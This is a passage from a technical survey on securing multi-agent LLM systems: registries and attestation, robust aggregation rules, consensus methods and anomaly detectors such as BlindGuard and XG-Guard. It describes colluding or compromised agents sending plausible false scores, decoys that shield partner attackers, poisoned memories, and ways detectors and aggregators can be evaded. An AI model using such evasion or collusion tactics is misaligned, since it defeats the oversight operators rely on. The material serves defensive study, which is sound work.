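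Control of a domain is weak evidence that an agent is honest, and it doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, because one owner can register many agents. To limit these attacks, an operator has to count organisations or approved deployments instead of names.

*A2A Trust* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes an agent whose certificate mistakenly allows it to issue certificates of its own. The agent can then create child agents that bypass the registry's checks. Every signature in the chain is valid, so software that checks only signatures would admit all of them.

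A dishonest registry can withhold an agent's record or give different answers to different clients. Chandra points out that checking signatures can't reveal either problem, because a missing record has no signature to check and two conflicting records may both have valid signatures. The proposed remedy is to ask several registries, from several points in the network, and compare the answers. A registry that fails to respond isn't treated as denying that the agent exists, so an ordinary outage isn't mistaken for an attack.

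This works only if the registries are independent, because two registries that copy the same source will agree even when that source is wrong. Chandra also acknowledges that a registry could give one client the same false answer whichever route the client uses to query it, while giving other clients correct answers. Only a public log would reveal this. The draft comes with working software but no evidence of how well it detects dishonest registries in practice.

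None of these drafts is an internet standard. In July 2026, an IETF meeting in Vienna considered forming a working group on agent discovery. One participant complained that the group would solve an easy problem and had "no plan to solve anything difficult" (IETF minutes, 2026). Hayes (2026) reports in a trade news article, *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, that the proposed charter was not adopted. For now, an operator will probably have to run a private registry, though this is simpler for a swarm within one organisation.

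### Attestation

A valid key shows which agent sent a message, but not whether someone has replaced the software that uses the key. Attestation provides evidence about that software. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a verifier sends a challenge to a device. A trusted module in the device checks the software and returns a response, which the verifier compares with the expected state. The challenge is random and new each time, so the device can't replay an old response.

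Many computers have a chip for this purpose, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It keeps records of what the computer has loaded in special registers. Software can't simply write a chosen value to such a register. Each new measurement combines with the old value through a hash function:

$$\text{new value}=H(\text{old value}\,\|\,\text{measurement})$$

If the computer records that a malicious program has loaded, loading harmless programs afterwards can't restore the register's earlier value. The chip can sign the register's contents with a key that never leaves the chip in readable form.

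Checking thousands of devices one by one is slow, so researchers have developed attestation for groups. In SEDA, the first such scheme, devices form a tree. Each device combines the results from those below it and passes them up, and the device at the top reports to the verifier. In ESDRA, neighbours check one another and report suspects, which avoids relying on a single verifier. In DARPA, devices send regular signals to their neighbours and report any neighbour that stays silent for too long, because an attacker needs time to tamper with a device physically.

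Combining devices' results reduces the number of messages but can lose detail. Hsu and colleagues use a method that merges many authentication codes into one of the same length. If the merged code fails the check, the owner knows something is wrong but needs further tests to find the device. An attacker may also attack a device just after it has passed a check. Frequent checks shorten the time such an attack can go unnoticed, but they can't eliminate it.

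These schemes were designed for sensors, cameras and similar equipment, and they only partly suit language-model agents. An operator could attest the agent's program, its tools and its standing instructions. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company would have to attest it. But the text in an agent's context changes at every step, so there is no expected value to compare it with, and an agent that picked up a bad plan from that text would still pass attestation.

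### Stolen keys and control of the registry

Someone who steals a key can send validly signed reports until the operator revokes it. Keeping the key in secure hardware makes theft harder, but an attacker who controls the agent may not need to steal the key, because the signing program will sign whatever the agent submits unless it is restricted. The program should therefore refuse reports for other tasks and second reports for the same round.

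Agents should also avoid passing credentials to one another. In A2A, an agent that needs permission in the middle of a task can pause and ask for it, and the request may travel through a chain of agents. If the credential comes back the same way, every agent in the chain can read it, so the specification recommends a separate secure channel. Ghumare adds that the pause doesn't authorise anything. Similarly, a signed "GO" from a peer proves only who sent it, so the receiving software must still check whether the sender has authority to approve the action.

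Revoking a key works only if clients find out about it. The A2A specification forbids the use of revoked keys, but it encourages clients to store copies of agent cards to save traffic. A client that doesn't check for revocation may keep using a withdrawn card until its copy expires. Keys that expire at the end of each run limit the damage without relying on every client to check.

The operator must also decide which old messages to trust after a signing key is stolen. Reports from before the theft may be sound, but the thief can put an earlier date on a new one. If each report includes a hash of the previous one and the aggregator has already published the chain, a backdated report won't fit into it. An independent log of when each report arrived also helps.

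Whoever controls the registry can defeat all of these checks by adding identities, replacing keys or revoking honest agents. An agent with the kind of administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained to the package repository could create as many valid voters as it needed. The registry should therefore be out of the agents' reach and separate from the aggregator. A second person should approve each new identity, and every change should be recorded in a log that administrators can't erase.

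### False reports with valid signatures

Signatures don't reveal that an agent has drifted or read a planted page, because it still signs its reports with the right key. In OWASP's example, every agent that consulted the false refund policy would have signed its decisions correctly. If the two bad agents among the nine send 1.00 to everyone, their messages are consistent and their signatures are valid. The published calculation is also correct, and work continues at an average of 0.687.

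Lamport and colleagues recognised the same limit in ordinary machines. Their procedures can make every processor use the same reading from a faulty radar, but can't correct the reading. For important inputs, they recommend several separate radars. The equivalent for agents is evidence from sources that don't share an author, a database or a model, since nine signatures on conclusions drawn from one poisoned document don't make that document more reliable.

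## Combining reports so that a few bad ones cannot decide the result

In the nine-agent example, the two false scores of 1.00 can lift the result above 0.65, the threshold for continuing work, even if every report is signed. The aggregator can prevent this without knowing which reports are false by using a rule that gives extreme values little influence.

### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle value of the sorted reports. Here the sorted scores are 0.55, 0.57, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63, 0.64, 1.00 and 1.00, so the median is 0.61 and the work stops. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of reports from each end and averages the rest. Without the two highest and two lowest scores, the average is 0.612, so the work also stops. Trimming removes two honest scores as well, but this has little effect because the other honest scores are close to them.

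Now suppose four agents have gone bad and report 1.00, while the five honest agents report 0.57, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.63. The trimmed mean still drops only two of the false scores, so it rises to 0.768 and the work continues. The median is 0.63, so under that rule the work stops. If a fifth agent goes bad and reports 1.00 too, the middle report is a false one and the median becomes 1.00.

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad reports that can push its result as far as an attacker likes, or to the end of the scale if reports must lie between 0 and 1. For the trimmed mean, it is just above the share that the rule drops from each end, and for the median it is half. No rule that treats all reports alike can have a breakdown point above half. If five agents report 1.00 and four report about 0.60, for example, the numbers are equally consistent with the five being honest and with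 the four being honest.

The average has a breakdown point of zero, and giving some agents more weight than others doesn't help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of reports tolerates a single Byzantine member. If agent $b$ has the weight $w_b$ and wants the result to be $U$, it needs only to send

$$v_b=\frac{1}{w_b}\Big(U-\sum_{i\neq b}w_i v_i\Big)$$

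This requires a scale without limits and knowledge of the other reports. Both are realistic in the setting Blanchard and colleagues studied, where computers train a model together. Each computer sends a gradient, a long list of numbers that describes how the model should change. Most of the theory of robust aggregation comes from research on this kind of training.

| Rule | Bad reports it can tolerate among nine | Result with two reports of 1.00 | Result with four reports of 1.00 |
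|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.687 | 0.777 |
| Trimmed mean (two from each end) | 2 | 0.612 | 0.768 |
| Median | 4 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The median has a drawback when everyone is honest. *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2024) explains that a rule less sensitive to outliers also makes less efficient use of good data. If honest errors follow a bell curve, a large group needs about 57% more reports for its median to be as precise as its average. This loss of precision is usually acceptable when an aggregator combines nine scores into one yes-or-no decision.

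### Reports with several numbers

Agents often report more than one number, such as their confidence in each possible cause of a fault. The aggregator could take the median of each number separately, but the medians may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose there are three possible causes, and each of three agents puts all its confidence in a different one. Their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every cause is 0, so the combined report rules out all three, although every agent was certain that one of them was right.

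The geometric median treats each report as a point in space and finds the place with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$z=\arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y-v_i\rVert$$

In the example, the geometric median assigns one third to each cause. When each report is a single number, it is the ordinary median. There is no general formula for the geometric median, so a program starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the reports, giving more weight to those nearer the current guess.

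*Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) gives its breakdown point as half, like that of the ordinary median. How close it stays to the honest reports before that point is a separate matter. According to *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026), if $B$ of $n$ reports are bad and $B$ is less than half of $n$, then

$$\lVert z-\bar v\rVert\le 2\left(1+\frac{B}{n-2B}\right)d$$

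where $\bar v$ is the average of the honest reports and $d$ is their average distance from it. The denominator is small when the honest agents have only a narrow majority. Among nine agents, the result can be up to 2.8 times $d$ away from the honest average with two bad agents, and up to 10 times with four. A group can therefore be below its breakdown point and still get a poor result if its honest members disagree a good deal.

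Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one of the submitted reports. For each report $v_i$, the aggregator finds the $n-f-2$ other reports closest to it, where $f$ is the number of bad agents it should tolerate, and adds up the squared distances:

$$k_i=\sum_{j\in C_i}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of those closest reports. The rule selects the report with the lowest total. With the original nine scores and $f=2$, it compares each report with its five closest neighbours. The scores 0.60 and 0.61 tie for the lowest total, 0.0039, while each report of 1.00 has a total of 0.579. The rule therefore selects 0.60 or 0.61, and the work stops.

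Krum requires $n\ge 2f+3$, so it can tolerate at most three bad agents among nine. If the operator sets $f$ to 4 anyway, Krum compares each report with only its three nearest neighbours. Four false reports of 1.00 are then each at distance zero from the other three, and Krum selects 1.00. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly different version that compares each report with more neighbours and works for any $f$ below half of $n$. With the same five honest and four false scores, that version selects 0.60.

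The original proof also requires honest reports to be close together. The condition in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) limits the typical error in an honest gradient to less than about a sixth of the true gradient's length when two of nine workers are bad.

Krum suits written answers because it returns an answer that some agent actually wrote, whereas the geometric median of nine embeddings may correspond to no text at all. But if each agent makes a mistake on a different criterion, every report contains a mistake, including the one Krum selects. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that any rule that returns one of its inputs has this weakness. Taking the median for each criterion separately would remove these scattered errors. MultiKrum, which averages several of the reports with the lowest totals, often does better than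 Krum in practice, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust.

### Attacks from inside the honest range

If the group takes the median of its reports, an attacker gains nothing by sending extreme ones. In the original example, two false scores of 0.62 give a median of 0.61, the same as two scores of 1.00. A sensible attacker will therefore send ordinary-looking numbers, which can still decide the outcome when honest agents disagree.

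Suppose seven honest agents score a plan at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.64, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.75. Their average is 0.634 and their median is 0.64, both below the threshold for continuing, so the work should stop. Two bad agents then each report 0.69. The median of all nine scores is 0.68 and the trimmed mean is 0.66, so the work continues under either rule. The false reports don't look unusual, because two honest agents gave higher scores.

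*A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes the best-known attack of this kind, in which small changes to many of a model's parameters either spoil its training or plant a hidden backdoor. The paper claims that the attack evaded every defence available at the time. Schroth and colleagues explain that the attacker uses a bell curve to choose a value close enough to escape rejection but far enough away to disturb the result.

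Schroth and colleagues replace this rule of thumb with a search. They measure how much a false report $z$ changes the result of any aggregation rule:

$$\mathrm{sc}(z)=N\,\big[\mathrm{agg}(\text{honest reports and } z)-\mathrm{agg}(\text{honest reports})\big]$$

The attacker looks for the $z$ that makes this change largest. In their earlier work, this search defeated every rule they examined that handles each coordinate separately. They then extended it to many rounds of training, where the attacker keeps pushing in the same direction because random pushes would partly cancel out. These attacks are hard to carry out because the attacker must know the rule and have a good idea of what the honest workers will send. An agent that reads its peers' scores on a shared board before submitting its own meets both conditions.

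An attacker's small shifts to the median can add up if each round starts from the previous result. When agents adjust their scores towards the last median, they carry any distortion into the next round, where new disagreement gives the attacker room to shift the median again. Agents can avoid carrying the distortion forward by scoring each draft afresh against the instructions. Having agents submit their scores before they see the others' also helps, as does a scoring guide precise enough that honest scores fall close together.

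An operator who fears a false "continue" more than a false stop can use a stricter rule, such as requiring seven of the nine scores to be above the threshold. If at most two agents are bad, any plan that passes then has the approval of at least five honest agents. The plan above would have failed, with only five such scores. However, two bad agents and one honest doubter can block a sound plan under this rule.

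### Groups without a central aggregator

Where agents exchange scores directly, each one can apply a robust rule to the scores it receives. The standard method is Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR). In each round, an agent takes the neighbours' values that are above its own and discards up to $F$ of the highest, then takes those below its own and discards up to $F$ of the lowest. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

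Suppose an agent with a score of 0.60 and $F=2$ receives reports of 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 1.00 and 1.00 from its neighbours. It discards both reports of 1.00, along with 0.55 and 0.58. If it gives equal weight to the remaining report and its own score, it moves to 0.615. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) points out that the agent doesn't need to know the layout of the network or identify the bad neighbours.

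Because each agent discards values, whether the agents can agree depends on how they are linked. Suppose ten agents form two camps of five, and each agent is linked to every other member of its own camp and to exactly one agent in the other. The first camp scores a plan at 0.40, the second at 0.80, and $F=1$. Each agent in the first camp discards the one higher value it receives, and each agent in the second discards the one lower value, so the scores stay at 0.40 and 0.80. The camps never agree, even though no agent is bad.

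This network looks well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it would require removing five of its ten agents. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses a similar stalemate to argue for a different measure. A network is $r$-robust if, for every two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. In the ten-agent network, no agent in either camp has more than one neighbour outside that camp, so the network is not even 2-robust.

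W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement, within the range of their starting values, if each has at most $F$ bad neighbours and the network is $(2F+1)$-robust. With $F=1$, this requires an agent with three neighbours outside its group. One of the three may be bad, and the agent may discard the value of another, which leaves one honest value to break the stalemate. A network that links every agent to every other is as robust as possible for its size, with $r$ equal to half the number of agents, rounded up. Nine agents linked this way are therefore 5-robust, which is enough to tolerate two bad ones.

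The condition applies to the number of bad neighbours each agent has, not the total number of bad agents. A large group can contain many bad agents as long as they are spread out, but an attacker who can choose which agents to compromise will pick several neighbours of the same agent.

A program can do this filtering before an honest model sees the proposals, as in Anand and Pappas's experiment described earlier. A local version of their filter also improved agreement in sparser networks that met the robustness condition, though the agents had to agree only on numbers.

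### Written answers and claimed confidence

Written answers are harder to combine. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that classical fault tolerance works with values that are identical byte for byte, which language models rarely produce. For example, one agent may write "stop the release" and another "do not ship yet". An operator can often avoid the problem by asking agents for a score or a choice from a fixed list. Otherwise, a model has to judge which answers agree and which are good.

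CP-WBFT, a method described in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses agents' confidence to choose the group's answer. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group selects the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. One agent that claims 1.0 therefore beats six that agree on a different answer at 0.95, which is why the method collapsed when Lee and colleagues added an adversary that always claimed certainty.

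Zheng and colleagues report that the method works with six Byzantine agents out of seven, well above the classical limit of less than a third. But their "Byzantine" agents ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and reported their confidence honestly. The good agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. For each dataset, the researchers picked ten questions that strong models answered well and weak models answered badly. The experiment shows that a confident expert can sometimes persuade six weaker colleagues. If the expert lied, the same mechanism would spread its false answer.

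The results were uneven even in this favourable setting. In a fully connected group, average accuracy on the maths questions rose from 70% to 90%. On questions about whether a request is safe to answer, it rose only from 26% to 30%, and it fell in three of the seven arrangements of agents tested.

A second version trains a small classifier to estimate, from the numbers inside the model, whether an answer is right, instead of asking the agent how confident it is. In separate tests, the best classifiers were correct on 84% to 95% of answers. When fully connected groups used this version, the one good agent's correct answer spread to all seven agents on every question. This answers part of the criticism from Lee and colleagues, because an agent can't raise its score just by claiming to be sure. But it requires access to the inside of every model, which an operator who rents models from another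 company usually doesn't have. The estimate may also be high for an agent that believes a planted falsehood.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues proposed Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) in May 2026. It adapts the idea behind W-MSR to written answers. Each agent decides how far to trust the answers it receives.

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
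2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It scores each answer it received. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently, compare the results and return a single number.
4. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to $F$ of the worst.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that it is correct.
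6. It scores the new answer, and the group repeats steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds.

W-MSR discards values from both ends because a number can be too high or too low, whereas SAC discards only from the bottom because a high score is supposed to mean a good answer. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be only $(F+1)$-robust. Seven fully connected agents are 4-robust, so SAC allows three bad neighbours ($F=3$) and W-MSR allows only one.

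The guarantee is also weaker: each agent keeps at least one answer, any bad answer it keeps scored no lower than the worst answer from a reliable agent, and the network stays connected after filtering. An agent that misjudges its neighbours can discard three honest answers and keep a false one without violating any of these conditions. The proof concerns the scores a model gives, so it offers no protection against a false answer that the model scores highly.

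In the commonsense test described earlier, which mixed strong and weak agents with one adversary, average accuracy after six rounds was 14.3% with CP-WBFT and 69.5% with SAC. These averages include the adversary, which was always wrong, so the highest possible average was 86%, with the other six agents always right. A majority vote after the last round was right on 5 of the 30 questions with CP-WBFT and on 25 with SAC.

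Thirty questions is a small sample, but Lee and colleagues also ran small open models on the full versions of five commonsense benchmarks. CP-WBFT fell from 46.7% to 34.7% on these, while SAC rose from 46.9% to 48.9%. The direction is the same as in the thirty-question test, but the final gap is 14 percentage points instead of 55. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, SAC raised the strong agents from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

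The method is expensive. With $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, it needs

$$n(1+2T)$$

calls to a model, because each agent answers once and then makes one call to score and one to revise in every round. Seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls for each question, compared with seven if every agent answers once and a program counts the votes.

That simple vote is a better baseline for judging SAC than CP-WBFT, because the adversary was built to exploit CP-WBFT's weakness. In one experiment, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on problems from a mathematics competition. All four solved every problem on their own, so a majority vote on their first answers would have been right every time. Six rounds of discussion under SAC lowered their accuracy to 93%, which was still far better than the 10% with CP-WBFT. SAC makes more sense when agents need to revise their work based on what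 others have found, as the weaker models did on MATH-500.

The adversary was also easy to spot, because in every round it sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question. Lee and colleagues didn't test a false answer backed by a persuasive argument, or one containing hidden instructions for the model that scores it. They name overconfidence as a likely cause of failure, because an agent that is sure of a wrong answer may discard every correct one.

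### Separate workers and evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which a group of worker agents answers a question independently and a separate group of evaluator agents judges the answers. The evaluators score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or departs from the instructions. They exchange signed scores, and each evaluator computes the geometric median of the scores for every answer. The answer with the highest total wins.

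In Jo and Park's method, no single agent leads the process, so a bad leader can't delay it. In a simulation, the method took about 221 seconds regardless of the number of bad agents, while two methods with leaders took longer with each consecutive bad leader. Their method assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest, and that messages arrive within a known time.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs was right 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of vote on a leader's proposal. Jo and Park estimated the vote scores without running the votes, by assuming that a leader's answer would win if it ranked about a third of the way down the list for one kind of vote and halfway down for the other. The comparison therefore shows that higher-ranked answers were more often correct, but it is only weak evidence of how a real vote would perform.

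One test of resistance to bad evaluators used a single question. Eight honest evaluators using different models scored the answers alongside colluding evaluators, which gave full marks to a bad worker's answer and zero to the others. A correct answer won with up to six colluders, but the bad answer won with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were still honest.

Seven bad reports out of 15 is below the geometric median's breakdown point of half, although Jo and Park describe this as the method's theoretical limit. The bound given earlier is a better explanation. With that many bad reports, the result may be as far from the honest evaluators' average as 16 times their average spread, and these evaluators disagreed widely, giving the eventual winner total scores between 66 and 100. With five criteria, honest evaluators who disagree pull the result in slightly different directions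 and partly cancel each other out, while seven identical reports all pull the same way.

The ordinary median of the total scores would have done better here. With seven zeros added, the median for the best honest answers drops to the lowest honest score, 66. With seven scores of 100 added, the median for the bad answer rises only to its highest honest score, 39. Two answers tie at 66, and both are correct. One question isn't enough to show which rule is better in general, but when a decision depends only on the total, adding up the criteria scores before taking the median avoids this weakness.

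### What the classical guarantees assume

Chu also argues, with some justification, that classical fault tolerance assumes behaviour that others can check. An ordinary computer in such a system runs a known program, so another computer can run the same program on the same input and detect a false output. Two honest language-model agents, however, may answer the same question differently, so a mismatch does not prove that either is faulty. Chu credits Jo and Park with proving that the classical guarantees fail for this reason, but their paper contains no such proof and itself relies on an honest majority.

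Medians, trimmed means and Krum are less exposed to this objection than protocols that compare exact outputs. They use only the reported values, and the program that combines these values behaves predictably even if the agents don't. They do require honest reports to lie close together and near the right answer, so if the honest agents share an error, the median will have it too.

CP-WBFT replaces checking with a model's judgement of its own answer, while SAC and DecentLLMs replace it with a model's judgement of other agents' answers. This lets them handle text, but the guarantee then depends on how well the model judges. In Jo and Park's example, the evaluators scored a wrong answer 83 and a correct one 56.

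All three still assume a limit on the number of bad agents. SAC requires the operator to choose $F$, and DecentLLMs needs an honest majority in both groups. The limit must hold each time the agents report, so bad behaviour that spreads can break it between one round and the next, as happened to the trimmed mean when the number of bad agents rose from two to four. The median is a better choice for an operator who can't estimate this number, because it has no parameter to set and works as long as most agents are still honest.

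The tests also use questions with one right answer, mostly maths or multiple-choice questions. Lee and colleagues restrict their method to tasks with objectively verifiable answers. An agent can check a peer's solution to an equation by solving the equation itself, but it can't check a research plan or a decision to release software that way, because two good answers may differ and a bad one may look reasonable. The questions about safe requests in Zheng and colleagues' tests come closest to such decisions. On those questions, the version that relied on agents' stated confidence brought a large gain in only one of the seven arrangements of agents.

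## Detecting agents that behave unlike the others

A median stops two false scores from deciding the outcome, but it leaves the two bad agents in the group. They can still write to shared memory, use their tools and pass their behaviour on to other agents. To stop that, somebody has to identify them, usually by outlier detection.

### What to compare, and with what

A detector can examine the content of an agent's messages, its tool calls, its contacts with other agents, or how any of these change over time. If an agent that summarises invoices starts requesting the staff calendar, its summaries may read as well as before. A program that compares only text would miss the change, while one that counts tool calls would catch it. An agent that passes on a planted instruction may make no unusual tool calls, but its messages will contain the instruction.

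The detector also needs something to compare each agent with. Comparing an agent with its peers works well when several agents do the same job, because a change in the task affects them all and none stands out. It works badly when every agent has its own role, or when most of the group has gone wrong and the outlier is honest. Comparing an agent with its own past behaviour, as Rath's stability index does, suits specialised roles but can't expose an agent that was bad from the start. A third option is to compare the agent with a model of normal behaviour, trained on records of runs without attacks. This model can take the agent's context into account, but it may flag anything missing from those records.

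### BlindGuard, step by step

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of normal behaviour with a comparison between peers. Its detector needs no examples of attacks. It treats the group as a network, with agents as points and channels as links.

After each round of messages, a small language model called Sentence-BERT turns the response of agent $i$ into an embedding $x_i$. The program then adds context. It joins the agent's embedding to a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings and to the average for the whole group, and a small neural network $g$ turns the result into a new list of numbers:

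$$z_i=g\Big(x_i\;\Big\|\;\sum_{j\in N(i)}\hat A_{ij}x_j\;\Big\|\;\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_k\Big)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours, $\hat A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between agents $i$ and $j$, and the double bars join the lists end to end. The neighbours' part helps expose an agent that disagrees with those it talks to. The group average helps when several linked attackers agree with one another, because they may still differ from everyone else.

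The network $g$ has to learn what an abnormal agent looks like from normal runs alone. The program therefore picks some agents at random and corrupts their embeddings:

$$\tilde x_i=x_i+\alpha\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert}$$

The vector $\epsilon_i$ points in a random direction, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. Miao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8. In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the original embedding, so the corruption rotates the embedding by about 39 degrees. Training pulls the untouched agents' representations together and pushes the corrupted ones away from them.

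In use, each agent's score is the negative of its average similarity to the group:

$$s_i=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

Suppose there are seven honest agents and two bad ones. Agents in the same group have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and agents in different groups have a similarity of 0.2. Each honest agent scores −0.76 and each bad one −0.37. The program flags the $K$ agents with the highest scores and cuts the links they use to send messages to the others.

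The weak point is the artificial corruption. A real false answer is a fluent text about the same question, so its embedding doesn't differ from an honest answer's in a random direction. Miao and colleagues argue that their corruptions reflect meaning, but nothing in the formula ensures this. Their test of the same score on raw embeddings, without any training, provides better evidence for the method. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 50% for guessing. On commonsense questions, training raised the average AUC from 70% to 79% when attackers had altered agents' prompts, but only from 73% to 75% when they had planted false memories.

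### Results, and the trouble with a fixed number of flags

Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents in every test. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reused the design, gives the group size as eight. The attacks altered an agent's prompt, misused its tools or planted false memories. The agents were linked in a chain, a tree, a star or at random. With agents running on GPT-4o-mini, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 60% to 94%.

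The published AUC values mostly come in steps of 0.44 points, as they would if the researchers had calculated them from the three agents flagged in each of 60 runs rather than from the full ranking. If so, an AUC of 80% means that BlindGuard flagged 75% of the attackers and 15% of the honest agents.

The papers also report attack success, the share of agents that behave badly or answer wrongly after three rounds. In the star, attack success with altered prompts was 50% on commonsense questions without a defence and 22% with BlindGuard. However, attack success can fall even when the detector picks the wrong agents, because cutting almost any links slows the spread of a false answer. DOMINANT, an older detector, had an AUC of 47% in the chain, slightly worse than guessing, yet attack success fell from 42% to 30%. In one run, BlindGuard flagged the honest agent at the centre of a star, which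 stopped the attack only because all messages passed through that agent.

BlindGuard added about two seconds to a three-round run of roughly half a minute. It also reduced attack success in larger groups, from 30% to 6% with 20 agents and from 21% to 4% with 50.

Miao and colleagues set $K$ to 3 because they knew there were three attackers, but an operator doesn't know how many there are. A detector with $K=3$ always flags three agents. If there are three or more attackers, each honest agent it flags leaves one more attacker undetected. If six agents are bad, it misses at least three of them, and if none are bad, it flags three honest agents.

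The defence worked less well when $K$ was wrongly set to 2. On general-knowledge questions, the average attack success rate was 38% without a defence, 22% with three agents flagged and 28% with two. Miao and colleagues also tried flagging every agent above a fixed score. This worked about as well in the chain and the tree, but in the star and the random network, memory attacks succeeded about 15% of the time instead of 9%. They don't report how many honest agents the threshold flagged, which an operator would need to know to choose between the two methods.

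In groups without any attack, BlindGuard hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. But all the agents were answering the same question, and their majority was right at least 90% of the time even with no defence. Silencing three of eight agents does little harm in such a group, but it could stop the work in a group where each agent has a different job, such as planning a release, testing it or rolling it back.

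The fixed number of flags also made one test of collusion too easy. In that test, one compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to draw attention while its partners stayed subtle. Attack success with BlindGuard remained at 17% to 19% in the three networks with complete results, compared with 31% to 36% without it. But the decoy was one of the three attackers, so flagging it still left enough flags for its partners. With fewer flags than attackers, a decoy would protect its partners much better.

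In another test, attackers saw the correct answer and imitated its reasoning while defending a false answer. The AUC stayed between 76% and 84%, which is encouraging, though Miao and colleagues describe this strategy as simple. The failures they report suggest one that would be harder to detect. When agents had to estimate the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework, some attackers escaped detection by adding plausible remarks, such as that substitute teachers often still collect it. The detector also flagged some honest agents because they laid out the calculation in an unusual way.

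### Labelled attacks and word-level evidence

G-Safeguard, which Shilong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from examples with the compromised agents labelled. It works very well when the next attack resembles those examples. In Miao and colleagues' runs, its average AUC on memory attacks was 95% after training on memory attacks. After training only on altered prompts, it was 61%, not far above guessing, while BlindGuard reached 76%. Labelled examples therefore help against known attacks, but an operator who relies on them alone has little protection against new ones.

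Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, address another weakness of BlindGuard, which is that embedding a whole response may obscure a few dangerous words in a long, ordinary text. Their detector, XG-Guard, embeds each word or word fragment as well as the whole response. It averages the agents' representations to find the theme of the discussion, then measures how far each response and each word lies from that theme.

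XG-Guard's training doesn't use random noise. It teaches the detector that an agent belongs with the theme of its own discussion and not with that of a different one. The final score combines the two levels:

$$s=\hat s^{\,\text{response}}+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat s^{\,\text{response}},\hat s^{\,\text{word}}\big)\,\hat s^{\,\text{word}}$$

Both scores are on a common scale. Their covariance is positive if the two levels tend to rank agents in the same order and negative if they tend to rank them in opposite orders. When it is negative, the formula reverses the word scores, because a few extreme words can pull the word-level theme towards the attackers. When Pan and colleagues simply averaged the two scores on tool attacks, the AUC fell to 48%. Reversing the word scores is safe only if the response-level scores are right, which requires most agents to be honest.

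Pan and colleagues ran three detectors under the same conditions. The table shows their average AUC over the four kinds of network and includes a version of XG-Guard that ignored individual words.

| Attack | BlindGuard | XG-Guard, responses only | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt, commonsense questions | 78% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Altered prompt, general knowledge | 83% | 78% | 93% | 99% |
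| Altered prompt, school maths | 67% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| Misused tools | 86% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| False memories, PoisonRAG | 81% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| False memories, commonsense questions | 74% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

Word-level evidence improved every result by 5 to 15 points. But even without it, XG-Guard beat BlindGuard on five of the six attacks, so much of the improvement probably comes from comparing agents with the theme of a real discussion instead of training on noise. Pan and colleagues also varied some training settings between attack datasets. If they chose these settings by looking at attacked runs, XG-Guard's results depended on information that an operator facing an unknown attack wouldn't have.

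An investigator can use the word scores to decide where to look. In one example, XG-Guard highlighted "find the personal details", and in another, a claim that something "should be accepted as accurate". It also highlighted punctuation marks, because the embedding of a comma can carry meaning from the words around it. The highlighted words therefore don't prove what the agent was trying to do.

### A model that reads the interaction graph

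The detectors above work mainly from what agents write. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that also tracks what agents do. It builds a graph in which the nodes are agents and tools, and the links are messages and tool calls, recorded with their times and contents.

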